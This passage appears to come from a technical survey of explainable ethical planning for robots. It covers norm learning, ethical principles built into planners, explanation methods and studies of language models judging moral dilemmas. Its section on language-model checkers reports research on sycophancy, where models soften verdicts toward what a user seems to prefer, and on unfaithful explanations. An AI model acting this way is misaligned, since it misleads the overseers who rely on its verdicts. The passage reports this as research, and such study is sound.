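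The robot will now go to the shop and come home with nothing. The norm about bringing everything was its only reason to buy anything, so a user who meant "one item is fine" has stopped it from buying even one. The robot's answers revealed this, but the user had to ask the right question and notice that the reply didn't mention any shopping.

Trying to undo the mistake could make matters worse, because this system gives new norms priority over old ones. If the user restores the old norm by saying "You must leave the store while holding everything", it will rank above the norm against theft. According to that ranking, the robot should then steal whatever it can't afford, even though nobody has told it that stealing is acceptable. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a future version could show the user how the robot would behave with the new norm at different priorities, and ask which is best.

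A new norm also changes the robot's account of what it has already done. After the user says "You must not leave the store", the robot counts its earlier departure as a violation. To remove a norm, the user has to specify it exactly, and the system doesn't ask for clarification if the wording is slightly off. Kasenberg and colleagues didn't test the system with users, so it isn't known how often people would get the wording wrong. They also raise the possibility of letting only trusted users remove norms.

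### Asking in one's own words

Menus, action lists and set phrases all require users to learn the forms of input the program accepts. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, used language models as translators so that people could ask questions in their own words. An ordinary planner, not the language models, makes the plans, and another program works out which goals can't be achieved together.

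The researchers chose this arrangement because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. That reason may not last, since one of the papers they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Still, the arrangement lets people check the calculation behind an answer like "you can't do both".

Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner clashes with the match, which is in the current plan. The parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" One language model classifies this as a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner. The conflict program calculates that the match would have to be dropped, and another language model turns this into "You'd need to cancel the sports match." If the parent mentions a goal that is new to the system, such as never taking the children shopping,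 a third model writes it as a formula, `G ¬at(kid, store)`.

To test the conversational version, Fouilhé and colleagues recruited 131 people online and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's day. The day was too short to fit all 19 activities, each worth between one and three points. Sixty-six people could type questions freely or click on suggested ones, while the other 65 picked them from templates. Participants saw only which activities each plan included, not the plans themselves.

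Conversation made little difference to how well people planned. They averaged 20.8 points out of 27 with conversation and 20.5 with templates, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ten people in the conversation group found the best combination, compared with nine in the template group. People did find the conversational explanations more helpful.

They also asked half as many questions, 11.4 on average compared with 22.8. But a single question could trigger several calculations, such as when someone asked whether *any* other activity would fit. Their questions triggered an average of 41.7 calculations per person.

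In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational explanations helped the people who used them most. Keener participants may instead have both asked more questions and planned better, but the template group should then have shown the same pattern.

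The study included no ethical rules, and its points represented a family's preferences. The researchers also turned off the feature for entering new goals so that everyone would work on the same problem. A moderator who wants to tell the robot "don't frighten him" would need that feature, and its accuracy is untested.

### Catching misunderstandings

Free conversation is of little use to people who don't know what to ask. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that users often struggled to come up with questions, and that the questions they did ask were all rather similar. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest up to three questions at each step. In the main study, 61.7% of the questions came from these suggestions. (The percentage is based on 1,679 questions, about twice as many as 66 people asking 11.4 each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

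Suggestions also influence what people ask about. The system often suggested asking whether any other goals would fit, and these questions became by far the most common in the conversation group. If an ethical robot's suggestions were all about saving time, a moderator who relied on them might never ask about the lie. The robot could guard against this by always suggesting a question about any action in the plan that has a negative moral value.

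The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions, and the system had correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. If errors are equally likely for every question, about two out of three people who ask 11 questions will run into at least one error. Most of the errors were fairly harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. In other cases, the system treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it directly to the model that words the explanations, so the user got an answer that wasn't based on a new calculation.

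To help users spot such errors, the system tells them how it has interpreted a question before it gives the answer. It can do the same for goals. In a parcel example, a user types "deliver p2 before p0". The system replies that it interpreted this to mean that p0 is not delivered to Lopez until p2 is delivered to Jones. The user hadn't mentioned either destination, and can now see what the system assumed.

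This would matter if the moderator typed "don't upset him" and the model had no fact for Frank's distress. Fouilhé and colleagues instruct their translator to reply that a goal is unsupported when the translator can't express it, which would alert the moderator to the missing fact. But a language model might substitute the closest rule it can express, such as "never lie to Frank". The planner would then correctly report that begging satisfies the rule, even if begging upsets him too. If the system first read back "never lie to Frank", the moderator could object.

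Reading a suggestion back to the user can still miss errors in this system, because the same language model writes the formula and the plain-English version in a single response. It could get the formula wrong but still describe what the user meant, so the user might approve the wrong formula. A safer method is to generate the English from the finished formula with a separate program, as Kasenberg and colleagues' robot already does for simple norms.

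A system can translate a user's suggestion faithfully and still apply it to the wrong plans. "You must not lie to him" could be a request to remove the lie from today's plan, or a rule for every plan from now on. The 2021 system of Krarup and colleagues would treat it as a temporary constraint and leave the original model unchanged, while the shopping robot would treat it as a permanent norm that outranks all the others. The simplest check is to ask the user whether they mean just this time or always.

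If the answer is "always", the user should also see what the robot would do under the new rule before it takes effect. The shopping robot's "suppose" provides this preview, but only for the trip it has just made. Frank's moderator would also need to see the case where begging no longer works and the robot lets Frank's health decline.

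## Checking the suggestion against the rules

In their 2020 design for Frank's robot, Krarup and colleagues had the planner find a plan that followed the moderator's suggestion, then tested that plan against the chosen principle. This order can make a good suggestion look bad. Suppose the moderator proposes begging but forgets to rule out the lie. The planner might return a plan in which the robot both begs and lies. That plan fails under deontology because of the lie, but the moderator could conclude that the rules forbid begging.

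The 2022 system by Krarup and colleagues avoids this by adding both the principle and the suggestion to the planning model, so any plan the planner finds is a permissible way to do what the user proposed. If no such plan exists, the program removes the principle, keeps the suggestion and runs the planner again. The new plan breaks the principle, but the program needs a complete plan to show the user what is wrong with the suggestion.

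The plan from this second run may have faults that the suggestion doesn't require, because without the principle nothing steers the planner away from bad actions. If the robot can only carry out a suggestion by lying, the planner might return a plan that also includes a theft because stealing is quicker. Both the lie and the theft would then count against the suggestion.

### Building a principle into the planning model

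A planner has no separate input for ethical rules. The program therefore applies them the same way it applies suggestions, by rewriting the actions, the starting state or the goal so that only permissible plans count as solutions.

Deontology takes the least work to check. The program deletes every action with a negative value, so the planner can't include the lie to Frank in any plan.

For do-no-harm, deleting actions would be too strict. The principle allows a robot to muddy the floor if it mops up afterwards, because only the bad facts that hold at the end count. So the program gives each bad fact a marker that records whether the robot produced it. In the trolley problem, the changes look like this:

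```
Action "pull"      effects:  the five won't die, the one will die, done
                           + "produced: the one will die" becomes true
                           + "produced: the five will die" becomes false

Action "refrain"   effects:  done

Starting state               the five will die, the one won't die, not done
                           + both "produced" markers are false

Goal                         done
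                           + the five won't die, or their marker is false
                           + the one won't die, or their marker is false
```

At the start, the five are already going to die. Refraining doesn't set their marker, so the conductor can refrain and still reach the new goal. Pulling the lever sets the marker for the one person, who then dies, so no plan that includes that action can reach the goal.

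The recipe only creates markers for facts in their positive form. A modeller who considers "Frank is not healthy" bad should enter "Frank is ill" as a separate fact. Otherwise the robot could make him ill without setting any marker.

The markers also don't register harm that the robot causes indirectly. In the 2022 trolley model, "the one will die" is a direct effect of pulling the lever. In Lindner and colleagues' 2019 model of the same problem, pulling only switches the lever, and the deaths are effects of a separate event, the tram's advance. With that model, pulling would never set a marker, and the 2022 test would permit it. The 2019 test forbids pulling in either model, because the one person would have lived if the conductor had left the lever alone.

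That more thorough test can be very slow. Benninger (2018) found this in *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg that built an early version of the test into a planner. He used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares, and added a cat that the player could crush and a train that would crash into any crate left on the tracks. An ordinary planner solved each of his four puzzles in less than a hundredth of a second, but its solutions caused a crash in one puzzle and killed the cat in the other three.

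In the third puzzle, sparing the cat took 22 moves instead of 5. A version of the planner that tested only finished plans found this solution in under a second. Two of the three versions that ran the full test at every step were still searching at the one-hour limit. In the fourth puzzle, a crash the player couldn't prevent happened right at the start. The program then had to work out for many plans whether the player was to blame, and a 22-move plan has about 4.2 million combinations of moves to leave out. The fastest version took 12 minutes.

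Even a thorough check could give the wrong verdict. Benninger describes a plan that ends in a train crash, but if the player had skipped one move, they would have pushed the crate off the tracks. The program missed this because each move in the model specified its starting square. When the program skipped that move, the player was on the wrong square for the next one, so the program skipped that too and never reached the push. It therefore classified the crash as unavoidable and the plan as permissible. Rewriting the moves corrected the verdict but increased the time needed to prepare the model from less than a tenth of a second to 33 seconds.

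For utilitarianism, the program has to find the best outcome the robot can achieve. The 2022 system adds up the values of the facts in each possible final state and tries the states from best to worst. Among states of equal value, it first tries those that include the user's original goal. It makes each state the goal in turn and runs the planner. If the planner finds no plan, the program moves on to the next state. If the planner finds a plan and the state includes the original goal, the search ends and that state becomes the new goal.

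The planner may also find a plan that leads to a state where the original goal isn't achieved. The program then stops and reports that no permissible plan exists, because the robot could do more good by not achieving the goal. If a nap would do Frank more good than exercise and he can't have both, every plan that gets him to exercise is impermissible.

Each fact can be true or false, so the number of states doubles with every fact. Three facts give 8 states, but 30 give about a billion. At one second per state, checking them all would take 34 years. The small warehouse from the last section needs 34 facts just to record where everything is and which shelves are ready. The search can stop early if the robot can reach one of the best states, but a model often contains many very good states that the robot cannot reach.

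Lindner and colleagues note that the utilitarian check is very similar to *oversubscription planning*, in which not all goals can be achieved and the planner searches for the most valuable combination that can be. Planners designed for such problems might do better at the check, because they can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

### What the method guarantees

Krarup and colleagues claim that the method is *sound*, meaning that the robot could carry out any plan for the rewritten model in the original one, and that any such plan satisfies the principle. They also claim *weak completeness*, meaning that if the rewritten model has no plan, the original model has no permissible plan. The paper gives no proofs, but the claims are easy to verify for deontology, since a plan has no bad actions exactly when the planner could have built it from the actions left in the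 rewritten model.

The completeness is "weak" because the rewritten model may lose some permissible plans as long as it keeps at least one. Under utilitarianism, it keeps only one of the best final states. Suppose begging Frank and getting him a dog lead to different states, both worth 5. If the program searches for the best state before adding the suggestion "get a dog", and picks the state without a dog, the suggestion will seem to have no permissible plan. Adding the suggestion first avoids this, because the rule for ties then makes the program try a state with the dog before the other one.

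When a user asks to replace one action in the plan with another, a utilitarian search that starts after the replacement would compare only the outcomes the robot can still reach. If the replacement has ruled out the best outcome, the program would wrongly accept the best remaining one. It should instead compare the plan's outcome with every outcome the robot could have reached from the original starting state.

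All three claims also assume that the planner returns nothing only if there is no plan, but the timeouts in the last section show that this isn't guaranteed. Under utilitarianism, a timeout can make the program approve a bad plan. In the constructed example with Frank, begging led to the better state. If the planner timed out on that state, the program would move down the list, find the lie and approve it. To be safe, the program should stop when the planner times out and report that the answer is unknown.

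Even a perfect planner covers only what is in its model, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that perfect knowledge of every possible situation is extremely hard to achieve in practice.

### The conductor's two questions

In the 2022 trolley model, the survival of the five people is worth +5 and their death −5. The survival of the one person is worth +1 and that person's death −1. Neither pulling the lever nor refraining has moral value in itself.

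| | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the final state | −5 + 1 = −4 | 5 − 1 = +4 |
| Deontology | permissible: refraining isn't bad in itself | permissible: pulling isn't bad in itself |
| Utilitarianism | impermissible: −4 is less than +4 | permissible: no reachable state is worth more |
| Do-no-harm | permissible: refraining doesn't cause the five deaths | impermissible: pulling causes one death |

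The utilitarian search is short here. The two best of the eight possible states are worth 6 because nobody dies in them, but no action leads to either. The program next tries a state worth 4, which includes the goal and can be reached by pulling the lever.

In the story, the system works under do-no-harm and plans to refrain from pulling the lever. The conductor doesn't understand why it would let five people die instead of one. He asks, "Why did you refrain from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it?" and selects do-no-harm as the principle. The planner searches for a plan in which he pulls the lever without causing harm, but there isn't one. The program then removes the principle, and the planner returns a plan in which he pulls the lever. The program explains that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the five deaths, and that pulling the lever is impermissible because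 it causes the death of the one person.

The conductor isn't satisfied, so he asks the same question again and selects utilitarianism. This time the planner finds a permissible plan on its first run. According to the answer, refraining is permissible under do-no-harm because it doesn't cause the deaths of the five, and pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and decides to pull the lever.

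But the second answer uses a different principle for each plan, so both appear permissible. Each of the two principles the conductor tried permits one option and forbids the other. He asked about utilitarianism, but the answer omits that refraining is impermissible under it, so he could conclude that the choice is a matter of taste.

The remedy is to test both plans under the principle the user has just selected, as in the 2020 design. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program already has the best reachable value and only has to add up the value of the original plan. Krarup and colleagues did this in the texts for their user study. They wrote in the utilitarian explanation that refraining would be impermissible, so participants read a clearer answer than the conductor gets.

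### Four meanings of "no"

Suppose Frank's moderator suggests that the robot get his daughter to take him for walks, and the system rejects the idea. There are four possible reasons:

- **It is impossible.** She lives abroad, and nothing the robot can do will bring her to his door.
- **It is possible but impermissible.** She would come, but only if the robot told her that he was dying.
- **It is permissible but worse for the goal.** She can come on Sundays, so Frank would get one walk a week instead of one a day.
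- **The planner didn't find a plan in time.** There may be a good one.

The moderator needs to know why a suggestion was rejected. If it is impossible, there is no point in arguing about ethics. If it is impermissible, the moderator can question the rule or value behind the verdict. If it is only worse for the goal, they may decide that a walk with his daughter is worth six days without a walk. If the planner ran out of time, they can give it longer.

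Running the planner with and without the principle can separate these cases, provided that the program records whether the planner proved that there was no plan or just stopped looking:

| With the principle | Without the principle | What the user should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a plan | Not needed | Permissible, and better or worse for the goal than the original plan |
| Proves there is none | Finds a plan | Possible but impermissible |
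| Proves there is none | Proves there is none | Impossible |
| Proves there is none | Runs out of time | Not permissible, and perhaps impossible |
| Runs out of time | Finds a plan | Possible; permissible if this plan passes the check, otherwise unknown |
| Runs out of time | Runs out of time | Unknown |

The most misleading case is when the planner runs out of time looking for a plan that satisfies the principle, but finds one when the principle is ignored. If that plan contains a lie, the program can correctly report that the plan is impermissible and explain why. The moderator would naturally conclude that the suggestion itself is impermissible, even though a longer search might have found an honest way to carry it out.

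Timeouts may be common with ethical principles, judging by Krarup and colleagues' 2021 experiment with 840 random questions. The planner found no plan for 30 of the 120 questions that ruled out an action from its original plan, compared with 56 of the 720 questions of the other six kinds. Deontology also rules out actions, and it removes all the bad ones at once. Some of the 30 cases may have been impossible, since a plan of 12 actions can depend on every one of them.

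A principle adds another constraint to those the user has already set, so it also matters how well planners handle many constraints at once. In a second experiment, Krarup and colleagues took 30 problems and added up to 12 random constraints to each, one after another. With five minutes for each attempt, the planner found a plan for 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints in place. Usually a single constraint made a problem much harder, rather than the difficulty building gradually, and sometimes the next constraint made it easier again. A moderator who gets no answer may therefore get one by making the suggestion more specific.

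The system also should not assume that a permissible suggestion will make the plan worse at achieving its goal. On the harder problems in the 2021 experiment, random changes often led to better plans than the planner had found. In the best case, a plan shortened from 256 to 171 units of time. Since random changes can improve a plan this way, a person who knows Frank might well find one that is both kinder and quicker.

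### When a language model does the checking

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions written in plain English, which rely on a language model to apply the rules. The model reads a description of one plan and gives a verdict rather than searching through plans, so the wording of the description might affect the outcome. Users of these systems also rephrase their suggestions and argue with the answers, and the checker has to withstand both.

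In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on moral conflicts of the kind people post on Reddit. The study varied how each story was told but kept the conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same when surface details changed but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. If a model changed its verdict when it judged the same text again, it was also more likely to change it when the wording changed.

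*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) ran a simpler test on five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged ten scenarios in two wordings and gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine. With only ten pairs, the true rate could differ by about 20 percentage points. This doesn't contradict van Nuenen, since paraphrases are surface changes too. Changing only the characters' demographic details had more effect on some models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten scenarios, although this fell to one when it reasoned at length before answering.

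Telling a model which ethical theory to use doesn't make it consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports significant inconsistency in several models that were given a fixed ethical stance and slightly different versions of the same scenario. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models match human judgements well when prompted in some languages and poorly in others.

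A builder could remove much of this variation for Frank's robot by always describing plans in the same way. A program could turn the planner's list of actions into fixed sentences in the third person, in one language, including only those details about Frank that the rules mention. The moderator's own description of the plan would never reach the checker.

That would not help if the moderator then disputed the verdict. Language models tend towards *sycophancy*, adjusting their answers to what the user seems to think. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' judgments of an act on its own with their replies to the user who had described it. The replies tended to be more agreeable or to avoid taking a side. Such a model might judge the lie to Frank wrong when it reads the plan, and then tell a moderator who likes the plan that it has its merits.

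Training a model to be more consistent may not fix this. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model to argue its moral positions, and it then kept its verdicts when they reordered the options. But when they described the same conflicts from each party's side, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Showing the untrained model a few carefully chosen examples lowered the figure to 26.8%. With arbitrary examples, it was 48.8%. Even at 26.8%, the model's verdicts would be a poor basis for telling a moderator that a plan is permissible.

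Builders can test such a checker for this weakness beforehand. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), the model first commits to a verdict on a picture, and the user then disagrees. Without that commitment, it would be hard to tell sycophancy from uncertainty. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the researchers write the verdict into the model's previous answer themselves, using "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, and then have the user agree or disagree. This lets them measure the effect of the user's opinion separately from what the model would have answered anyway. A builder could do the same with "permissible" and "impermissible" for each of the robot's plans.

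A change of verdict isn't always a fault, though. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studied how eight models revise their judgements on dilemmas with no agreed answer, and treats sycophancy as one visible part of a more general process by which models update their beliefs. If the moderator points out that Frank has asked the robot never to mislead him, the checker should take that into account, but it should ignore the moderator saying "I disagree" for the third time.

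### Combining the two

A planner with a fixed ethical test gives the same verdict however often or insistently the moderator asks, as long as it has enough time and nobody alters the suggestion, the principle or the model. The test can also support a claim about every plan in the model, such as "there is no permissible way to do this". A language model can't establish this by judging individual plans, even a hundred of them, because the next one might be permissible.

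The same rigidity means that a good objection has no effect until somebody translates it into facts and values. If nobody has entered Frank's distress as a fact, the lie will pass the utilitarian test however often the moderator explains that it frightens him. A language model might raise the problem unprompted, because people have written a great deal about the fear of losing a companion.

A builder could therefore use the language model to look for gaps in the planning model, and use the planner to judge the plan. The language model would read the plan and list effects on Frank that the planning model leaves out, and the moderator would decide which to add. If it listed Frank's distress and the moderator added that as a bad fact, the utilitarian test would reject the lie in favour of begging.

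The language model's inconsistency does less damage in this role. If it misses an effect, the planning model is no worse than before, and the moderator can strike out any effect that makes no sense. Sycophancy could still do harm, because the language model might find fewer problems with a plan if its input shows that the moderator prefers it. The builder can reduce that risk by having the language model review both plans without indicating which one the moderator suggested.

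## Working out the reason for the verdict

Suppose Frank's moderator gives the robot a complete plan with three actions: bringing Frank his walking shoes, telling him the lie about being decommissioned, and locking him out of the house until he has walked round the block. In the planning model, bringing the shoes is good and the other two actions are bad. The system rejects the plan under deontology, which forbids any plan that contains a bad action. The moderator still has to find out what to change.

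### What settles the verdict and what would reverse it

The system could simply print the whole formula it tested. Lindner and Möllney point out that this would technically explain the verdict, but their do-no-harm formula already has eight parts for a trolley problem with one person on each track. They developed a method that picks out the few facts that matter, and Krarup and colleagues extended it to whole plans in their 2022 system. For the moderator's plan, it works like this:

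```
Test                  shoes not bad ∧ lie not bad ∧ lock-out not bad

Possible failures     {shoes bad}   {lie bad}   {lock-out bad}
Sufficient reasons                  {lie bad}   {lock-out bad}
Necessary reason                    {lie bad, lock-out bad}
```

The program first lists the smallest sets of facts that would make the plan fail. There are three, because one bad action is enough to make it fail. The program then deletes the sets that aren't true in this case. Bringing the shoes isn't bad, so two sets remain. Each is a *sufficient reason*, a smallest set of true facts that by itself settles the verdict.

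Finally, the program looks for a *minimal hitting set*, a smallest set that contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason. This set is the *necessary reason*, a smallest set of facts that must change before the verdict can change. Here it has to contain both facts.

The moderator's next suggestion depends on which kind of reason they get. If the robot only says that lying is bad, they might replace the lie with begging and submit the plan again, and the system would reject it because of the lock-out. With ten bad actions, this could take ten rounds. The necessary reason lets the moderator deal with both problems at once.

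The explanation "The plan is impermissible because lying and locking him out are bad" could mean that either action would be fine without the other. It would be clearer to say that each action is enough to rule out the plan, so both must be removed.

Lindner and Möllney expect sufficient reasons to be better for learning how the robot judges, and necessary reasons for working out what should have been different. They had started a user study to test this, but the paper doesn't report any results from it.

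Some reasons combine more than one fact. Under do-no-harm, the lie fails because it causes Frank's distress *and* his distress is bad. Neither fact is sufficient alone, but the verdict would change if either of them did, so each is a necessary reason. A moderator who wants a better plan needs the first reason, so that they can look for a plan that doesn't upset Frank. One who is checking the rules may need the second, which they can only answer by disputing that his distress is bad.

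Lindner and Möllney favour reasons like these, which are both necessary and part of a sufficient reason, because they tend to be short and to the point. The idea comes from the philosopher Mackie's work on causes. But such reasons don't always exist. If pulling a lever kills two people, each death is enough to make it impermissible, so preventing only one wouldn't make it permissible. The same is true of the lie and the lock-out. In these cases, the robot has to use one of the other two kinds of reason.

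When a plan is permissible, the pattern is reversed. A plan passes the deontological test only if none of its actions is bad. A permissible plan with 20 actions therefore has one sufficient reason containing 20 facts, and 20 necessary reasons containing one fact each. A complete explanation would be tedious, so the robot has to choose what to mention.

Finding the reasons can also take a long time. Lindner and Möllney's program explained a simple trolley verdict very quickly under do-no-harm, but took several minutes on a desktop computer under the principle of double effect, which is too slow for a conversation. The program lists every possible reason before it picks one, and the number of possible reasons can grow exponentially. Lindner and Möllney expected better algorithms to help.

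### Putting two plans side by side

A contrast case helps the robot choose what to mention. The 2022 system works out the necessary reason for the verdict on each plan and uses the difference between the two reasons to build its explanation. It then fills in a template, which looks roughly like this:

> The robot could [original plan]. This would be [verdict] under [principle] because [reason]. Alternatively, it could [suggestion]. This would be [verdict] under [principle] because [reason].

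For the moderator's first question, about lying rather than begging, the explanation would be: "The robot could lie to Frank. This would be impermissible under deontology because lying is bad in itself. Alternatively, it could beg him to exercise. This would be permissible under deontology because begging is not bad in itself." If both plans started with fetching Frank's shoes, the explanation wouldn't need to mention that step.

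However, leaving out what the plans have in common can remove the reason the moderator needs. Suppose they compare the three-action plan with their first attempt to repair it, in which the robot begs but still locks Frank out. The original plan fails because of the lie and the lock-out, and the repaired plan fails because of the lock-out. If the program removes everything the two reasons share, it leaves only the lie for the original plan and nothing for the repaired one, so the moderator would learn that the repaired plan is impermissible but not why.

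Krarup and colleagues' trolley example doesn't raise this problem, because its two reasons have nothing in common. A safer approach is to use the difference to show what the change achieved, then list everything that is still wrong: "Begging removes one of the two problems. Locking him out is still bad."

### Rules, goals and premises

Other systems look for reasons in different places, and they are easiest to compare on a single rejected suggestion. The shopping robot bought the glasses but couldn't afford the watch as well, and its user now suggests that it should have left the shop with both.

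The shopping robot of Kasenberg and colleagues gives a *norm-based justification*, which compares the rules that each course of action would break. It says that it could have left with both the glasses and the watch, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the user then asks how it would have done so, the robot describes picking up both items, paying for the watch and walking out. If asked which rules this would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If asked why that would have been worse, it answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

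To produce these answers, the program builds an alternative course of action in which the robot does what the user asked about. It compares the rules broken in each case, taking their priorities into account. For the last answer, it finds a smallest list of broken rules that outweighs what the robot actually did wrong.

The same comparison can show that a choice was arbitrary. When the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and that it would have bought the watch instead. The robot also corrects questions based on false assumptions. If the user asks why it didn't buy anything, it answers that it bought the glasses.

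The method assumes that the robot has already found the best course of action, so it doesn't allow for the user's alternative being better. That assumption is safe in a small shop where the program can compare every course of action. A robot with a less thorough planner would also need a way to tell the user that their alternative was better.

Fouilhé and colleagues explain a plan using *conflicts* and *corrections*. A conflict is a set of goals that the planner can't achieve together, though it could achieve the rest if it dropped any one of them. A correction is a minimal set of goals that the planner can drop to achieve all the others.

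In the paper's example of a family's day, cooking dinner clashes with attending the children's match. The two goals together form the conflict, and dropping either one corrects it. (The paper prints the conflict as two separate sets, one for dinner and one for the match, which would mean that neither goal was possible even alone.) The program uses conflicts to answer "why not?" and corrections to answer "how?". When there is more than one conflict, each correction must include at least one goal from every conflict. Finding corrections from conflicts is the same calculation as finding necessary reasons from sufficient ones.

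In the shop, the goals would be to bring the glasses, bring the watch and pay for everything. The robot can achieve any two of these, but not all three. The three corrections are therefore to give up the glasses, give up the watch or give up paying. The program would list theft as an option alongside going without a watch, because it treats all goals alike.

A builder could prevent this by making payment a fixed rule instead of a goal. Then the conflict would contain only the glasses and the watch, and the user would hear that they can't have both. But that answer leaves out the moral rule that makes them incompatible. A more informative answer would be, "You can't have both unless I steal one, and I won't do that."

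In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, Mahesar and Parsons (2021) turn the explanation into a debate. The planner presents an argument with premises and a conclusion. If the user questions a premise, the planner has to defend it with another argument.

The example uses three toy blocks, with A on B and B on C. To put C on A, the planner first has to take A off B. The user asks whether that is possible. The planner answers that the action's preconditions are met, because A is on B and has nothing on top of it. Users can ask four types of question: whether the plan is a solution, whether an action is possible, whether a state can arise and whether a goal can be achieved. They can't ask the same question about the same item twice, so the debate always ends. If the planner can't defend a premise, the plan is invalid.

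Mahesar and Parsons prove that the argument for a plan survives every challenge exactly when the plan is valid, which means only that it works. Walking out with the glasses and the watch works, so the shopping robot could successfully defend the theft. To reject the plan, a builder would have to add an ethical argument, for example that the robot hasn't paid for the glasses, that taking unpaid goods is theft, and that theft is impermissible. The user might then point out that they had paid for the glasses the day before.

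Mahesar and Parsons' system couldn't handle that reply, because it assumes that users accept all the facts in the planning model. It also treats an explanation as acceptable once the user stops asking questions, even though the user might have given up.

The table below compares how the approaches handle the same suggestion. The first row assumes that the model contains an action for taking unpaid goods and marks it as bad. The last row assumes that a builder has added the ethical argument.

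| Type of reason | Why the robot can't leave with both | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | Taking unpaid goods is bad in itself | Replace that action |
| Norm-based justification | It would break a more important rule than leaving the watch behind | Question the order of the rules |
| Conflict | The robot can't bring the glasses, bring the watch and pay for everything | Choose which goal to give up |
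| Argument | The glasses are unpaid, taking them is theft, and theft is impermissible | Challenge one of the premises |

### The reason the user needs

All four answers are correct, but none includes the simplest solution, giving the robot more money. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot says only that buying everything was impossible, even when the user asks directly why it didn't. The price matters because it limits what the robot can buy, but these methods look for reasons in the rules, the goals or the user's proposed plan.

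A person would probably have mentioned the money. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people why adding a constraint had made a plan worse or impossible. The tasks involved a delivery service, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover. In one case, a delivery became impossible when the driver had to use a large truck without refrigeration. Sixteen of the 20 answers mentioned that the truck was too heavy for a bridge on the route.

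The participants wrote 160 explanations. The researchers classed 123 of them as causal because they explained why the plans differed (e.g. "it's too heavy for the bridge"), and the other 37 as descriptive because they only described how the plans differed (e.g. "It takes a longer route").

To check whether a detail was a cause, the researchers removed it from the planning model. If the constrained plan then became as good as the original, that detail fully explained the difference. Participants cited 265 details, and 159 of them passed this test. Only one answer relied on the constraint itself, which amounts to saying that the plan is worse because of what the user asked for.

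The same test would find the missing reason in the shop example. If a program removed the price limit from the model, the robot could buy both items without breaking any rules. The robot could then tell the user, "I didn't have enough money for both, and I won't steal." The user would learn how to get what they want and why the robot didn't get round the problem itself.

The study also suggests that an explanation should cite only a few details. Of the 151 explanations that cited at least one removable detail, 71 cited one, 73 cited two or three, and only seven cited more. Planning programs can produce far longer lists. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, the family's 19 activities led to 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

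The program has to choose between explanations, and the shortest isn't always the most useful. For example, a user may prefer to give up two minor errands rather than the match. Fouilhé and colleagues have a language model select and summarise the explanations, but they didn't measure whether its summaries were correct.

People's explanations aren't always correct either. The researchers found that 48 of the 265 details had no effect on the difference between the plans. In the satellite task, several participants blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although this could happen while the satellite was doing something else. A robot should therefore imitate the form of people's explanations but calculate the content. The tasks didn't involve moral questions, so the study doesn't show whether people explain why a plan is forbidden in the same way as they explain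 why it is slow.

The explanation of why a plan is forbidden can stop too soon. "Lying is bad" passes the removal test, because the lie would be permissible under deontology without that value. But a moderator who thinks Frank's health justifies the lie already knows that the robot considers lying bad. They want to know why. The shopping robot has the same limitation, since its explanation that theft is worse than forgetting the watch only restates the order of its rules.

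Lindner and Möllney acknowledge this gap. They imagine someone who is told that an action causes a death and asks why that makes it impermissible. They leave open whether more information or a dialogue would answer this best. They also cite the philosopher Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you does no harm" may apply a principle correctly, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares about them. Frank might feel the same about a robot that encourages him to exercise because begging isn't bad in itself.

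A program can't justify a value from the number alone. A builder could store a short note with each value, recording who chose it and why. For lying, the note might record that after a previous carer deceived Frank, his daughter asked the robot never to deceive him. The note wouldn't prove that the value is right, but it would give the moderator a reason to consider and a person to discuss it with.

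### When a language model explains itself

In the formal systems, the verdict and the reason come from the same calculation. If the program rejects the lie because it is marked as bad, removing that mark removes the objection. But when a language model judges a plan against rules in plain English, it writes both the verdict and the reason as text, and the stated reason may have had little to do with the verdict. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

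Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations of their answers are faithful. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction.

The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

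```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, meaning the explanation removes about 27% of the errors.

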